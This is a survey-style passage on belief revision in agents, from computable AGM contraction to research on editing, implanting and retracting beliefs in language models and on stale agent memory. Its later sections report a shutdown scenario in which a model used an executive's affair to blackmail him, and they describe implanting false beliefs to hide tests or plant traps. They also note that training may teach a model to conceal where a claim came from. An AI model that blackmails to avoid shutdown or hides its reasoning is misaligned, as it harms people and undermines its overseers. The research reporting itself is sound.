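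LTL contains infinitely many sentences with different meanings, such as "the cell will be empty in one step" and "the cell will be empty in two steps". Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, prove that in a wide class of such logics, including LTL, some contractions satisfy all the AGM postulates but cannot be computed by any program. Restricting which belief sets the agent may hold does not remove the problem as long as infinitely many belief sets remain. A designer needs only one contraction that a program can compute, so the existence of uncomputable ones need not prevent the design of an agent.

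Klumpp and Ribeiro describe how to build an agent that represents its beliefs as a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads a timeline, an endless list of which claims are true at each step, and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. The agent believes whatever is true on every accepted timeline. To give up N, it adds the most plausible timelines on which N is false, much as an agent with spheres adds the nearest situations. A second automaton orders timelines by plausibility. It reads two timelines side by side and accepts the pair if the second is more plausible.

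The ordering must meet two conditions. "Mirroring" requires that if neither of two timelines is more plausible than the other, any timeline more plausible than one is more plausible than both. "Maximal cut" requires that for every sentence except a logical truth, the timelines on which it is false include at least one that none of the others exceeds in plausibility.

A designer can easily violate maximal cut by accident. Suppose a designer trusts a sensor and ranks timelines as more plausible the later the sensor's first fault occurs. Suppose the controller must then give up the belief that the sensor will never fail. For any timeline with a fault, one with a later first fault is more plausible, so no timeline with a fault is the most plausible. The controller therefore has no timeline to add and goes on believing that the sensor will never fail.

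In *Constructive Preference Relations*, Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026) prove that no program can decide, for every ordering automaton, whether it satisfies maximal cut. Their proof uses simple computers whose memory cannot grow beyond the length of their input. They build an ordering in which each state of such a computer is less plausible than the state that follows it. If the computer can run forever, its limited memory means it must eventually repeat a state, and the repeating states form a circle with no most plausible member. A program that could check maximal cut could therefore tell whether such a computer has any state from which it never halts, which is known to be undecidable.

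A program can find a violation if there is one, given enough time, but it cannot always confirm that there is none. Mirroring is decidable, though the check may take exponential time. Gaißer and colleagues suspect that maximal cut remains undecidable even for orderings that satisfy mirroring, but they have not proved it. Their result does not prevent an engineer from proving by hand that a particular ordering is sound.

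They also give four constructions that always satisfy both conditions, so that a program can compute the contraction:

- A finite list of ranks, each of which the designer describes with a formula or an automaton.
- "The sooner, the better": a timeline is more plausible the sooner a chosen sentence becomes true.
- Distance: a timeline is more plausible the closer it is to one that fits the agent's current beliefs. The distance between two timelines is the largest difference between them at any single step, for example the number of claims on which they disagree.
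- A hierarchy, in which a second ordering breaks the ties that the first leaves.

These constructions guarantee that the contraction is computable and satisfies all eight postulates, but the designer can still choose a bad ranking. Suppose the controller ranks timelines by how soon N becomes true. When it gives up N, the most plausible timelines that violate N are those with one violation now and none afterwards. The controller therefore still believes that, from the next step on, the arm will never move while a person is present, even though nobody has fixed the software.

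With the distance ordering, the controller may give up too many beliefs. A timeline on which a person is beside the moving arm at noon differs from what the controller expected by one claim at that step. On a second timeline, the gate also stands open at one o'clock, but the largest difference at any step is still one. The two timelines are therefore equally plausible, so the controller also loses its belief that the gate always stays locked. A designer can prevent this with a hierarchy that ranks timelines first by whether the gate stays locked and then by distance.

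### Worst cases and approximations

A complexity class describes the hardest problems of each size, which an agent may never meet. Modern programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly. The problem is also easy for Horn rules, which lead from a list of plain claims to one plain claim. Both rules in the robot cell have this form. Goldszmidt and Pearl show that System Z+ can rank n rules with on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests, then answer each question with about log n tests. For 1,000 rules, that is on the order of ten million tests to rank them and about ten per question. Each question needs few tests because each test halves the range of ranked rules left to search.

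A designer cannot assume that revision problems will be easy to compute if strangers can add to the agent's beliefs, because someone who wanted to delay a revision could send messages designed to make it slow. Faster computers also don't help if the problem is undecidable.

An agent that runs out of time has to approximate. Almeida and Casals warn that approximations may lose the theory's guarantees, and that researchers still don't understand well how approximations and guarantees are related. Which guarantee the agent loses depends on the shortcut. Suppose E has one kernel that relies on the presence sensor and another that relies on a light curtain, and the controller stops searching after finding the first. It deletes W, but its base still implies E, so it violates the success postulate without detecting the failure. If it instead deletes every belief it has not had time to rule out as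 support for E, it will give up E but may also lose its belief that the arm's brake is worn.

To reduce the danger, until the search is complete the controller should not rely on E to justify running the arm at full speed, and it should keep treating the brake as worn.

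## Controlled tests of language models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, so researchers can't simply list its beliefs, as an engineer can with the robot cell's controller. If the model has anything like an entrenchment ordering, nobody wrote it down. To find out what the model gives up, researchers have to tell it something, give it contrary evidence, and compare its responses.

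### What "belief" can mean for a language model

The simplest evidence of what a model believes is its answers to questions. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from the activations whether the model treats a statement as true. A third method is to give the model a task that depends on the statement and see what it does. These kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, so the claim that a model "believes" something means little unless the reader knows how the researchers measured the belief.

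How the information reached the model also matters. Training changes the weights, and the change lasts until somebody trains the model again. Text in the prompt affects the model only during the conversation it appears in.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems with changing a model's weights to correct a single fact. Several are old problems of belief revision. If an engineer edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit does not settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country. An edit also usually consists of a question and a new answer with no source attached, so the model cannot weigh how reliable the information is. An agent that spends computation on keeping its beliefs coherent also has less left for its task.

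Other problems are specific to language models. A model learns from text by many people and may express the beliefs of whichever person it is imitating, so there would be no single belief set to revise. It may instead be more like a database that people curate. It can express uncertainty in words or in the probabilities it gives to the next word, and it isn't clear which an edit should change. Hase and colleagues also ask why a little extra training on questions and answers should trigger any process of belief revision that the model has learned.

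Later experimenters mostly avoid these questions by defining belief through behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. This makes belief measurable, but a model that is only playing along with a claim can then count as believing it.

### An edited model against an ideal reasoner

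It is hard to grade a language model's belief revisions when nobody knows the right answer. For example, someone who learns that an animal is a vertebrate, after thinking it was an invertebrate, should change their estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is difficult to say by how much. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training a language model only on noisy sentences they generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave an exact probability for each claim before and after a new fact was added, so the researchers could edit the language model with the same fact and compare the two.

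The edits carried over poorly to related facts, and the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. A similar failure in the robot cell would be a controller that registers that the sensor is broken but keeps the conclusions it drew from the sensor. Earlier studies had found similar inconsistencies in the text that edited models produce, and this study found that the probabilities were incoherent too.

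The experiment tested what happens when an engineer edits a model's weights, using models far simpler than commercial ones. A model that fails to work out the consequences of a fact edited into its weights might still do so when it reads the same fact in a prompt and can reason about it before answering.

### Changing the premises in a prompt

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests belief revision when new information arrives as text, which is how most users encounter it. It contains 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity. The researchers gave these to seven models and checked the responses against six AGM postulates for revision, which are closely related to the contraction postulates, and against the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated revision.

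All seven models usually accepted the new information (success) and avoided contradicting themselves (consistency). But they systematically violated inclusion and preservation, which the benchmark uses to test whether a model changes its beliefs as little as possible and leaves unrelated ones alone. When several revisions followed one another, the models kept information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect.

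Either mistake could be dangerous in the robot cell. A controller that keeps retracted information continues to rely on the sensor after a technician has reported the cut cable, while one that drops unaffected beliefs may discard the information that the arm's brake is worn.

The second mistake, losing unrelated beliefs, doesn't always violate AGM theory, however. The theory's preservation postulate protects old beliefs only when the new claim is consistent with all of them. When the new claim contradicts them, the postulates allow an agent to lose unrelated beliefs too, as happens in full meet contraction. A benchmark that penalises this loss is therefore stricter than the theory it is named after, and the stricter standard is better for safety-relevant premises.

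The models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions. Testing models on only one contradiction might therefore lead a designer to pick a poor one for an agent that has to work for weeks.

Both of those models date from early 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports a pilot test of three newer models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus. The models had to discover a rule from evidence that arrived turn by turn, mixed with irrelevant information. Because the task allows only a finite number of beliefs, a program could calculate exactly what the evidence supported at each turn. All three models made substantial errors on the 135 examples, even though the relevant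 evidence was explicit. The weakness therefore outlasted one generation of models, but it may not persist today, because these models are no longer the newest either.

A model that reasons well from fixed premises may still revise its conclusions poorly when a premise changes. *DeltaLogic* tests this by giving a model a logic problem, then making a small edit to the premises and asking again. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered 67% of the original problems correctly but only 47% of the edited ones. Where the edit changed the right answer, the model showed inertia, meaning it kept its old answer, in 60% of cases. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 95% before the edit and 85% after it. The Qwen3-1.7B figures come from only 30 problems, so its drop in accuracy amounts to six problems. Larger models may also behave differently.

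### Taking back a wrong answer

In those tests, someone else supplies the refutation, but a model may already know enough to refute its own answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back such answers without being asked.

The researchers asked questions that tend to produce mistakes, such as a request to name a politician born in New York City. If the model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer for the experiment only if the model's replies to such checks contradicted it, so that the model contained the information needed to detect its mistake. They then showed the model the original question with its own answer filled in and let it continue writing.

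| Model | Wrong answers retracted, Wikidata questions | Wrong answers retracted, questions about celebrities' parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

When the models did retract an answer, that answer was wrong between 77% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

One explanation is that the model represents the mistake internally but does not mention it. To test this, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the activations just after the model's own answer. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. So when the model answers wrongly, it mostly represents that answer as correct. The model has stored Clinton's birthplace, but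 that information doesn't affect how it assesses the answer it has just given.

Levi's distinction between an agent's commitments and its actual thinking describes this well. The model's knowledge commits it to rejecting the answer, but the model has not drawn that conclusion.

The researchers then changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between activations after correct answers and after incorrect ones, and added or subtracted it at the last word of the model's answer. All three models retracted more than 70% of their answers when steered towards "incorrect" and almost none when steered towards "correct". The 70% is a share of all answers in the dataset, including those that were right, so steering makes a model more likely to retract an answer but no better at finding mistakes.

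Part of the effect comes from giving the model a chance to check its answer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer to the Wikidata questions 74% of the time. Steering towards "incorrect" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model used the extra text to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Steering towards "correct" raised it to 99%. But Qwen 2.5 7B almost never stopped there even without steering, so stopping cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and Jia found that steering also changes how much the model attends to its earlier answer.

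After the researchers trained models to retract wrong answers and stand by right ones, the internal signal matched the facts more closely and the models' retractions improved. This suggests that a developer who wants an agent to admit errors should improve its ability to detect them as well as its willingness to apologise.

Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often correct themselves partway through an answer, and worked mainly with models of seven or eight billion parameters. The low retraction rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems that reason before they reply. The link between the internal signal and retraction may be more general, since the probes gave similar results on a model with 70 billion parameters.

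### How firmly models hold implanted beliefs

A model's own mistakes vary in ways that researchers cannot control. An implanted belief, one that researchers put into a model on purpose, lets them choose the claim and then measure how hard it is to dislodge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used three methods:

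- A system prompt, which is an instruction the model reads before the user's first message. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- A weight edit, which changes the stored association between a subject and a fact. The method was AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic-document training. A language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, and the researchers train the target model on them, mixed with ordinary web pages.

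They then tested what they call belief depth. To see whether the model used the fact indirectly, they gave it tasks and asked it for estimates where the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For instance, a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also probed the model's activations.

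| Test | System prompt | Weight edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect use in tasks and estimates | Model usually uses the fact | Model usually does not | Model usually uses the fact |
| Instruction to answer from first principles | Belief falls sharply | Belief gives way | Belief falls slightly |
| Four turns of debate | Model often gives up the fact | Belief gives way | Model usually keeps the fact |
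| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Detects them | Detects them | Misses the most plausible ones |

The system prompt scored about as well as document training on indirect use, and the difference between them appeared only when somebody challenged the belief. An agent that acts on a premise from its instructions may therefore hold that premise less firmly than its actions suggest.

The firmness of a belief also depended on how plausible the false fact was. The researchers sorted the facts by plausibility into four grades, and the table shows the results of document training for each grade.

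| Grade | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survives challenge; the probe misses every fact |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survives challenge; the probe misses three facts of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survives challenge; the probe detects the facts |
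| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile under scrutiny; the probe detects the facts |

The results for the most recent events deserve somewhat less weight because many of the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising. The falsehood that they had not happened was plausible to a model even without extra training, so the implanted belief had little to overcome in those cases.

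The probe in the last column was stricter than an ordinary truth probe. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts that the model already knew, and searched for a single direction in the activations that separated false from true. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. For most facts other than the egregious ones, an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, even when the claim had come from a system prompt. If the strict probe detects an implanted falsehood, that doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" more often than normal text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

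These results show something like entrenchment. Before training, the researchers measured the probabilities that the model gave to the true and false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, these probabilities accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the implanted fact later took hold. Firmer true beliefs were harder to replace, much as the theory assumes. The model's verbal ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted the outcome less well, so asking a model how firmly it believes something is a poor way to measure the strength of that belief.

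The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones, or none at all, but this had no strong effect on what the model came to believe. They also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and would make the model believe something false, which weakened only the egregious beliefs. When asked directly, models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed what the models believed. Unlike Goldszmidt and Pearl's method, this kind of training does not appear to adjust for how reliable a source is.

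More reasoning did not help much either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, or word fragments, about whether its knowledge was reliable. Belief in the false facts hardly changed with the length of the reasoning, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training does not reward models for questioning their deeply held beliefs. If so, a different kind of training might produce models that question them.

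Some models treated a fact as true in one setting and false in another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether such a model "believes" the law. An inspector who relied on either test alone would reach a confident but misleading conclusion.

### Beliefs supplied through a trained prompt format

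Document training has to be repeated for every new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and documents that took those facts for granted. They trained models on these documents, placing a tag with the relevant fact before each one, and then put facts the models had never seen into the tag. They trained some versions further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag.

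The training worked better when it covered more facts. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, accepted a new false fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the trained model came close to models that were trained on documents separately for each fact.

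The beliefs were less secure when challenged. The researchers asked the model about a false fact, told it that reliable sources contradicted the fact, and then said that they had checked authoritative references and it should correct itself.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Conversations in which it asserted the fact and still held it after both objections |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% |
| Trained on tagged facts | 47% |
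| Trained on tagged facts, then by reinforcement learning | 55% |

In the remaining conversations, the model either gave up the fact or never asserted it. Models trained on documents about a single fact more often continued to assert it.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point towards. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten at the end of the tag. The original model averaged 0.53 of these words per reading for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both, so its readings gave no sign of internal disbelief. Yet it failed to hold the fact in about half the conversations. Finding no internal sign of disbelief is therefore not evidence that a belief is firm.

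Before reinforcement learning, the lens readings did not predict which facts the model would hold. Afterwards they did to some extent, and the model was less likely to keep facts with higher readings when it met objections. Reinforcement learning also makes the behavioural results harder to interpret. The reward penalised any mention of the tag, even in the model's reasoning, so the model may have learned to conceal where a claim came from without believing it more. Model size may also matter. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B went along with new ones about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, which suggests that it mostly treated the tag as an instruction.

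Training also changed beliefs that it wasn't meant to change. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The original Qwen3-8B gave these an average probability of under 1% of being real. The figure rose to 34% after document training on a single false fact, and to 12% after training on tagged facts. The models remained confident that real things were real. They had become more credulous in general, which a test limited to the implanted fact would miss.

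### When a belief should give way

Developers have several safety reasons to implant beliefs in models. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so evaluators would like it to believe it is in real use. Researchers also implant beliefs to build models with known hidden faults, on which they can test detection methods. They can set traps by planting false information that a misbehaving model would act on. They can also try to replace dangerous knowledge, such as a step in making a weapon, with a plausible falsehood.

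All these uses need a belief that lasts. If one suspicious detail convinces the model that it is being tested, the evaluation fails. Slocum and colleagues therefore count it as success when a belief survives self-scrutiny and debate. But the beliefs they implanted were false and the objections to them were correct, so in a test of rational revision, the same result would be a failure. A document-trained model that tries to convert its opponent after four turns of sound argument against its belief is behaving like an agent with a protected belief.

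A model can keep such a belief by giving up something else. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the question pointed out that Apple's own history page puts its founding in Cupertino, California, in 1976. OLMo-2-7B replied that a rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters in 2006 had caused the confusion. The model invented this event, which let it accept that people associate Apple with Cupertino while keeping the false premise. The robot controller that protects its belief in the sensor does the same thing when it decides that it must have misread the report.

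A model also should not give up a belief whenever somebody objects. The two objections in the push-back test claimed that evidence existed but gave none. A user could say the same words about a true belief, so a model that always gave way would be easy to manipulate. In 2024, Hase and colleagues wrote that they wanted a model to accept any correction from a universally trusted source, however strange, and to resist changes from people it has no reason to trust.

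It matters whether resistance depends on the quality of the evidence, which an experiment could measure by challenging both true and false beliefs with both sound and empty objections. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* examines this question in poker, where a program can calculate what an opponent's bets imply about their cards. Across 1,084 stated beliefs, Llama-3.1-70B changed its estimates by three to six times too much, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. It gave the weakest class of hands a 17% probability, compared with the calculated 66%. The study covers one older model and one game, but it shows that a model can change its beliefs often without responding properly to the evidence.

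The tension is easier to manage when the implanted belief is temporary. Sutradhar and Roger adjusted their training so that the model accepted the training facts when the tag was present and was no more likely than before to assert them when it was absent. An evaluator can then make the belief resistant to what the model reads during a test and remove it afterwards by deleting the tag. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool, not for use in deployed models. That seems right, particularly because the model would remain more credulous even after the tag was deleted.

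When a model fails to give up a refuted premise that evaluators implanted, the consequences also depend on what the premise was. A model that still believes a system is real will treat a harmless copy with unnecessary care, but one that still believes the system is a simulation could damage a real one.

### From answers to actions

Most of these experiments score a model's written answers to questions. An agent could correctly answer that its sensor is broken and still move the arm, because the belief behind the answer may not control the action. Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing behavior when they had models write oven software and trading programs, and the false facts did affect that work. But the tasks had no real consequences, another model judged whether the results fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases.

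Other work found that beliefs implanted through documents do not always affect what a model does. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked about those subjects but not their behaviour on related tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. One difference from the oven example is that someone who programs an oven has to enter a temperature, whereas a belief about farming implies a particular action only when combined with a goal or a value.

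Sutradhar and Roger tested behavior more directly, using a premise about the model's own situation. Qwen3.6-27B played an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails in its inbox showed that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down at five o'clock. The researchers counted how often the model sent an email that used the affair to pressure him. In some runs, they also told it that the mailbox was a live corporate account and the deployment was real.

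| Where the model read that the deployment was real | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the trained tag | 8 of 120 |
| In the system prompt | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

The researchers concluded that the statement made no clear difference. Without it, the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. The training had a much larger effect than any statement about the deployment, although it was meant to affect only how the model treats facts in the tag. The untrained model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model did so in 33 of 240.

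A result like this could mean that the model did not believe the statement, or that it believed the statement but acted for reasons unrelated to it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If a controller decides how fast to move the arm without using its belief about the cell, changing that belief will not slow the arm down. The opposite result would also have been ambiguous, because a model can follow a statement in its prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore make no claim about belief for facts of this kind.

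To separate these explanations, researchers would need to design a task in which the right action clearly depends on the premise, then refute the premise while the agent is working. They could first check that the agent acts differently when told from the start that the premise is false. If it does, but doesn't change course when the premise is refuted partway through, the fault lies in how it revises its beliefs, not in how it chooses its actions.

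## Trials of agents with long-term memory

In the first session of a simulated history, a user asks a software assistant to verify a library called grouse. Grouse uses a machine-learning model called aspen, which is signed with a cryptographic key called onyx. All three pass, and the assistant records this in its memory. In session 23, the user mentions in passing a security notice that revokes onyx. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse. The assistant finds the note that grouse passed and publishes the library without checking it again, although it would now fail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, point out that every note in the assistant's memory was true when it was stored.

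A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers give long-running agents an external store of notes. Before each request, a program selects a few notes that seem relevant, about ten in this trial, and adds them to the prompt. The notice named only onyx and the request named only grouse, so the program could easily leave out the revoked key.

A more intelligent model would not solve this. Suppose two memory stores differ only in whether they record the revocation, and the program selects the same ten notes from both. The assistant receives the same prompt in both cases, so it must either publish grouse when the key has failed or withhold it when the key still works. It can avoid both mistakes only by running the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

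To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues generated 60 simulated worlds of software, research data and manufactured parts. An object passes only if its own verdict stands and everything it rests on passes. They told an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to reuse whatever its memory established and check only the rest. When its memory held plain facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that failed because of something they rested on. The rate was 55% when that failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away. The agent published about 1% of the objects whose own verdict had failed.

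### Recording what a verdict rests on

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict: the exact versions of the objects the verdict depends on. A language model fills in this field when it writes the note, because the user has often just pasted the information into the conversation. Before each request, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, the program shows the agent "not established" instead of "passed".

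The program removes "passed" and never replaces it with "failed". This is a contraction, so the agent has no belief about whether grouse passes until it runs the check. Doyle's truth maintenance system works on the same principle, but here a language model has to extract the justifications from conversation.

The table compares Tether with other memories in the same worlds. Mem0, Graphiti and A-Mem are existing memory systems for agents.

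| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, with every earlier verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent checked nearly everything instead of relying on them. In a related test, the researchers told the agent to publish anything its memory showed as passing. It published 37% of the objects with upstream failures when it used A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

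Tether's rule about newer versions is crude. It withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, and it could withdraw the same verdict again at the next request, even after a fresh check. The agent had to run extra checks as a result, but the rule never led it to publish a failing object.

Tether's weak point is recording links. In the main trial, the user stated what an object rested on in the same session in which the agent verified it. When that statement came one verification session earlier, the writer recorded 84% of the links and the agent published 9.4% of the objects with upstream failures. When it came two verification sessions later, the figures were 66% and 22%. The agent published only 1 of 370 objects with upstream failures when the whole chain was in the store, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

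The writer can also miss the refutation itself. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as both writer and agent, Tether let through 30% of the objects with upstream failures. About half of these mistakes involved a missing link, and in the other half the writer had never recorded the failure. The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language. When the user mentioned an advisory casually, giving only a range of affected versions, the writer left most of those versions marked as passing. With or without Tether's links, the agent then published about two thirds of the directly affected objects.

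### Noticing that a memory is out of date

The Tether trials used an explicit notice that something had failed, but in ordinary conversation people rarely announce which of their earlier statements no longer hold. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases. In one, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan his week around the bicycle.

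The benchmark contains two kinds of conflict. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In a Type II conflict, like the one about the broken leg, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three questions about each case, 1,200 altogether:

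- State resolution: does the user still cycle to work?
- Premise resistance: since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- Policy adaptation: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first figure in each cell of the table is for Type I and the second is for Type II. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is the researchers' own.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
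|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without added memory, at 55.2%. When asked directly, it recognised 92% of the outdated Type I beliefs, but when a question assumed such a belief, it corrected the belief only 30% of the time. Real users often ask questions that contain such assumptions. The newest models tested date from February and March 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about later models.

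Most of these cases are updates in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, meaning that the old belief was true until the world changed. For example, the user did cycle to work before he broke his leg. The assistant should keep the old belief as history but stop treating it as current.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also stronger than the evidence supports. In one Type II example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the answer marked correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could be on holiday, so a careful agent would stop assuming that the user is in Portland this week but would have little reason to conclude that the user has moved.

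When new information arrives, CUPMem uses a language model to review older memories that it might affect and decide whether to keep each one, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. It finds those memories using a fixed scheme of topics and also searches related topics, so after news of a move it checks beliefs about commuting. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better recognition of outdated beliefs and resistance to questions that presupposed them. It still scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro in policy adaptation.

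### Cascades over links that annotators supply

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, studied what an agent can do once it has the right links between memories, so their benchmark supplies those links by annotation. Each of its 100 cases contains six memories. The first supports the second, which the agent used to reach the third. The other three should stay unchanged.

Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms, has concluded that the hotel suits a trip, and has decided to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is full. A language model judges that the news replaces the first memory, and PACMI marks that memory as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from that memory and marks the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only. It keeps all the original text, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. PACMI answered all of the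 historical questions correctly, compared with 42% for a rival method that let a model rewrite old memories.

PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival, which was modelled on A-Mem. The cascade contributed little to this result. Removing it raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). A separate step that checks whether the question assumes something outdated mattered far more. Removing that step raised errors on the 100 questions with an outdated assumption from 3 to 50.

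The cascade had little effect because the store held only five entries. These all fit into the prompt, so the model usually had the new evidence whether or not the system had labelled its consequences. In the Tether trials, the revoked key was often missing from the prompt, and following the links accounted for nearly all the difference in results. PACMI's benchmark also cannot test whether a cascade retracts too much, because every memory downstream of the change needs a new label.

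### Proposing and verifying an invalidation

TRACE (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for failed premises when an agent rejoins a team after an absence. Suppose the agent leaves with a travel plan, and its teammates then change the hotel and the train. TRACE saves the agent's notes at departure and compares them with the team's records when the agent returns. If the records show that one item replaces or revokes another, TRACE applies that link directly.

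Other changes have no recorded link, and TRACE handles these in two steps. It first searches broadly for later events that might have undermined a saved item. A language model then examines each pair of event and item, together with its sources, and decides whether the event invalidates the item for the current task. TRACE therefore doesn't need a complete map of premises in advance, but it has to work out the missing dependencies at each return. It also checks whether the agent is allowed to see an item and where the item came from, and it withholds the notes if they don't cover the agent's unfinished duties.

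Xiong and colleagues, several of whom work at the company MemTensor, tested TRACE on a version of STALE's Type II conflicts.

| Model | Best of five simpler methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

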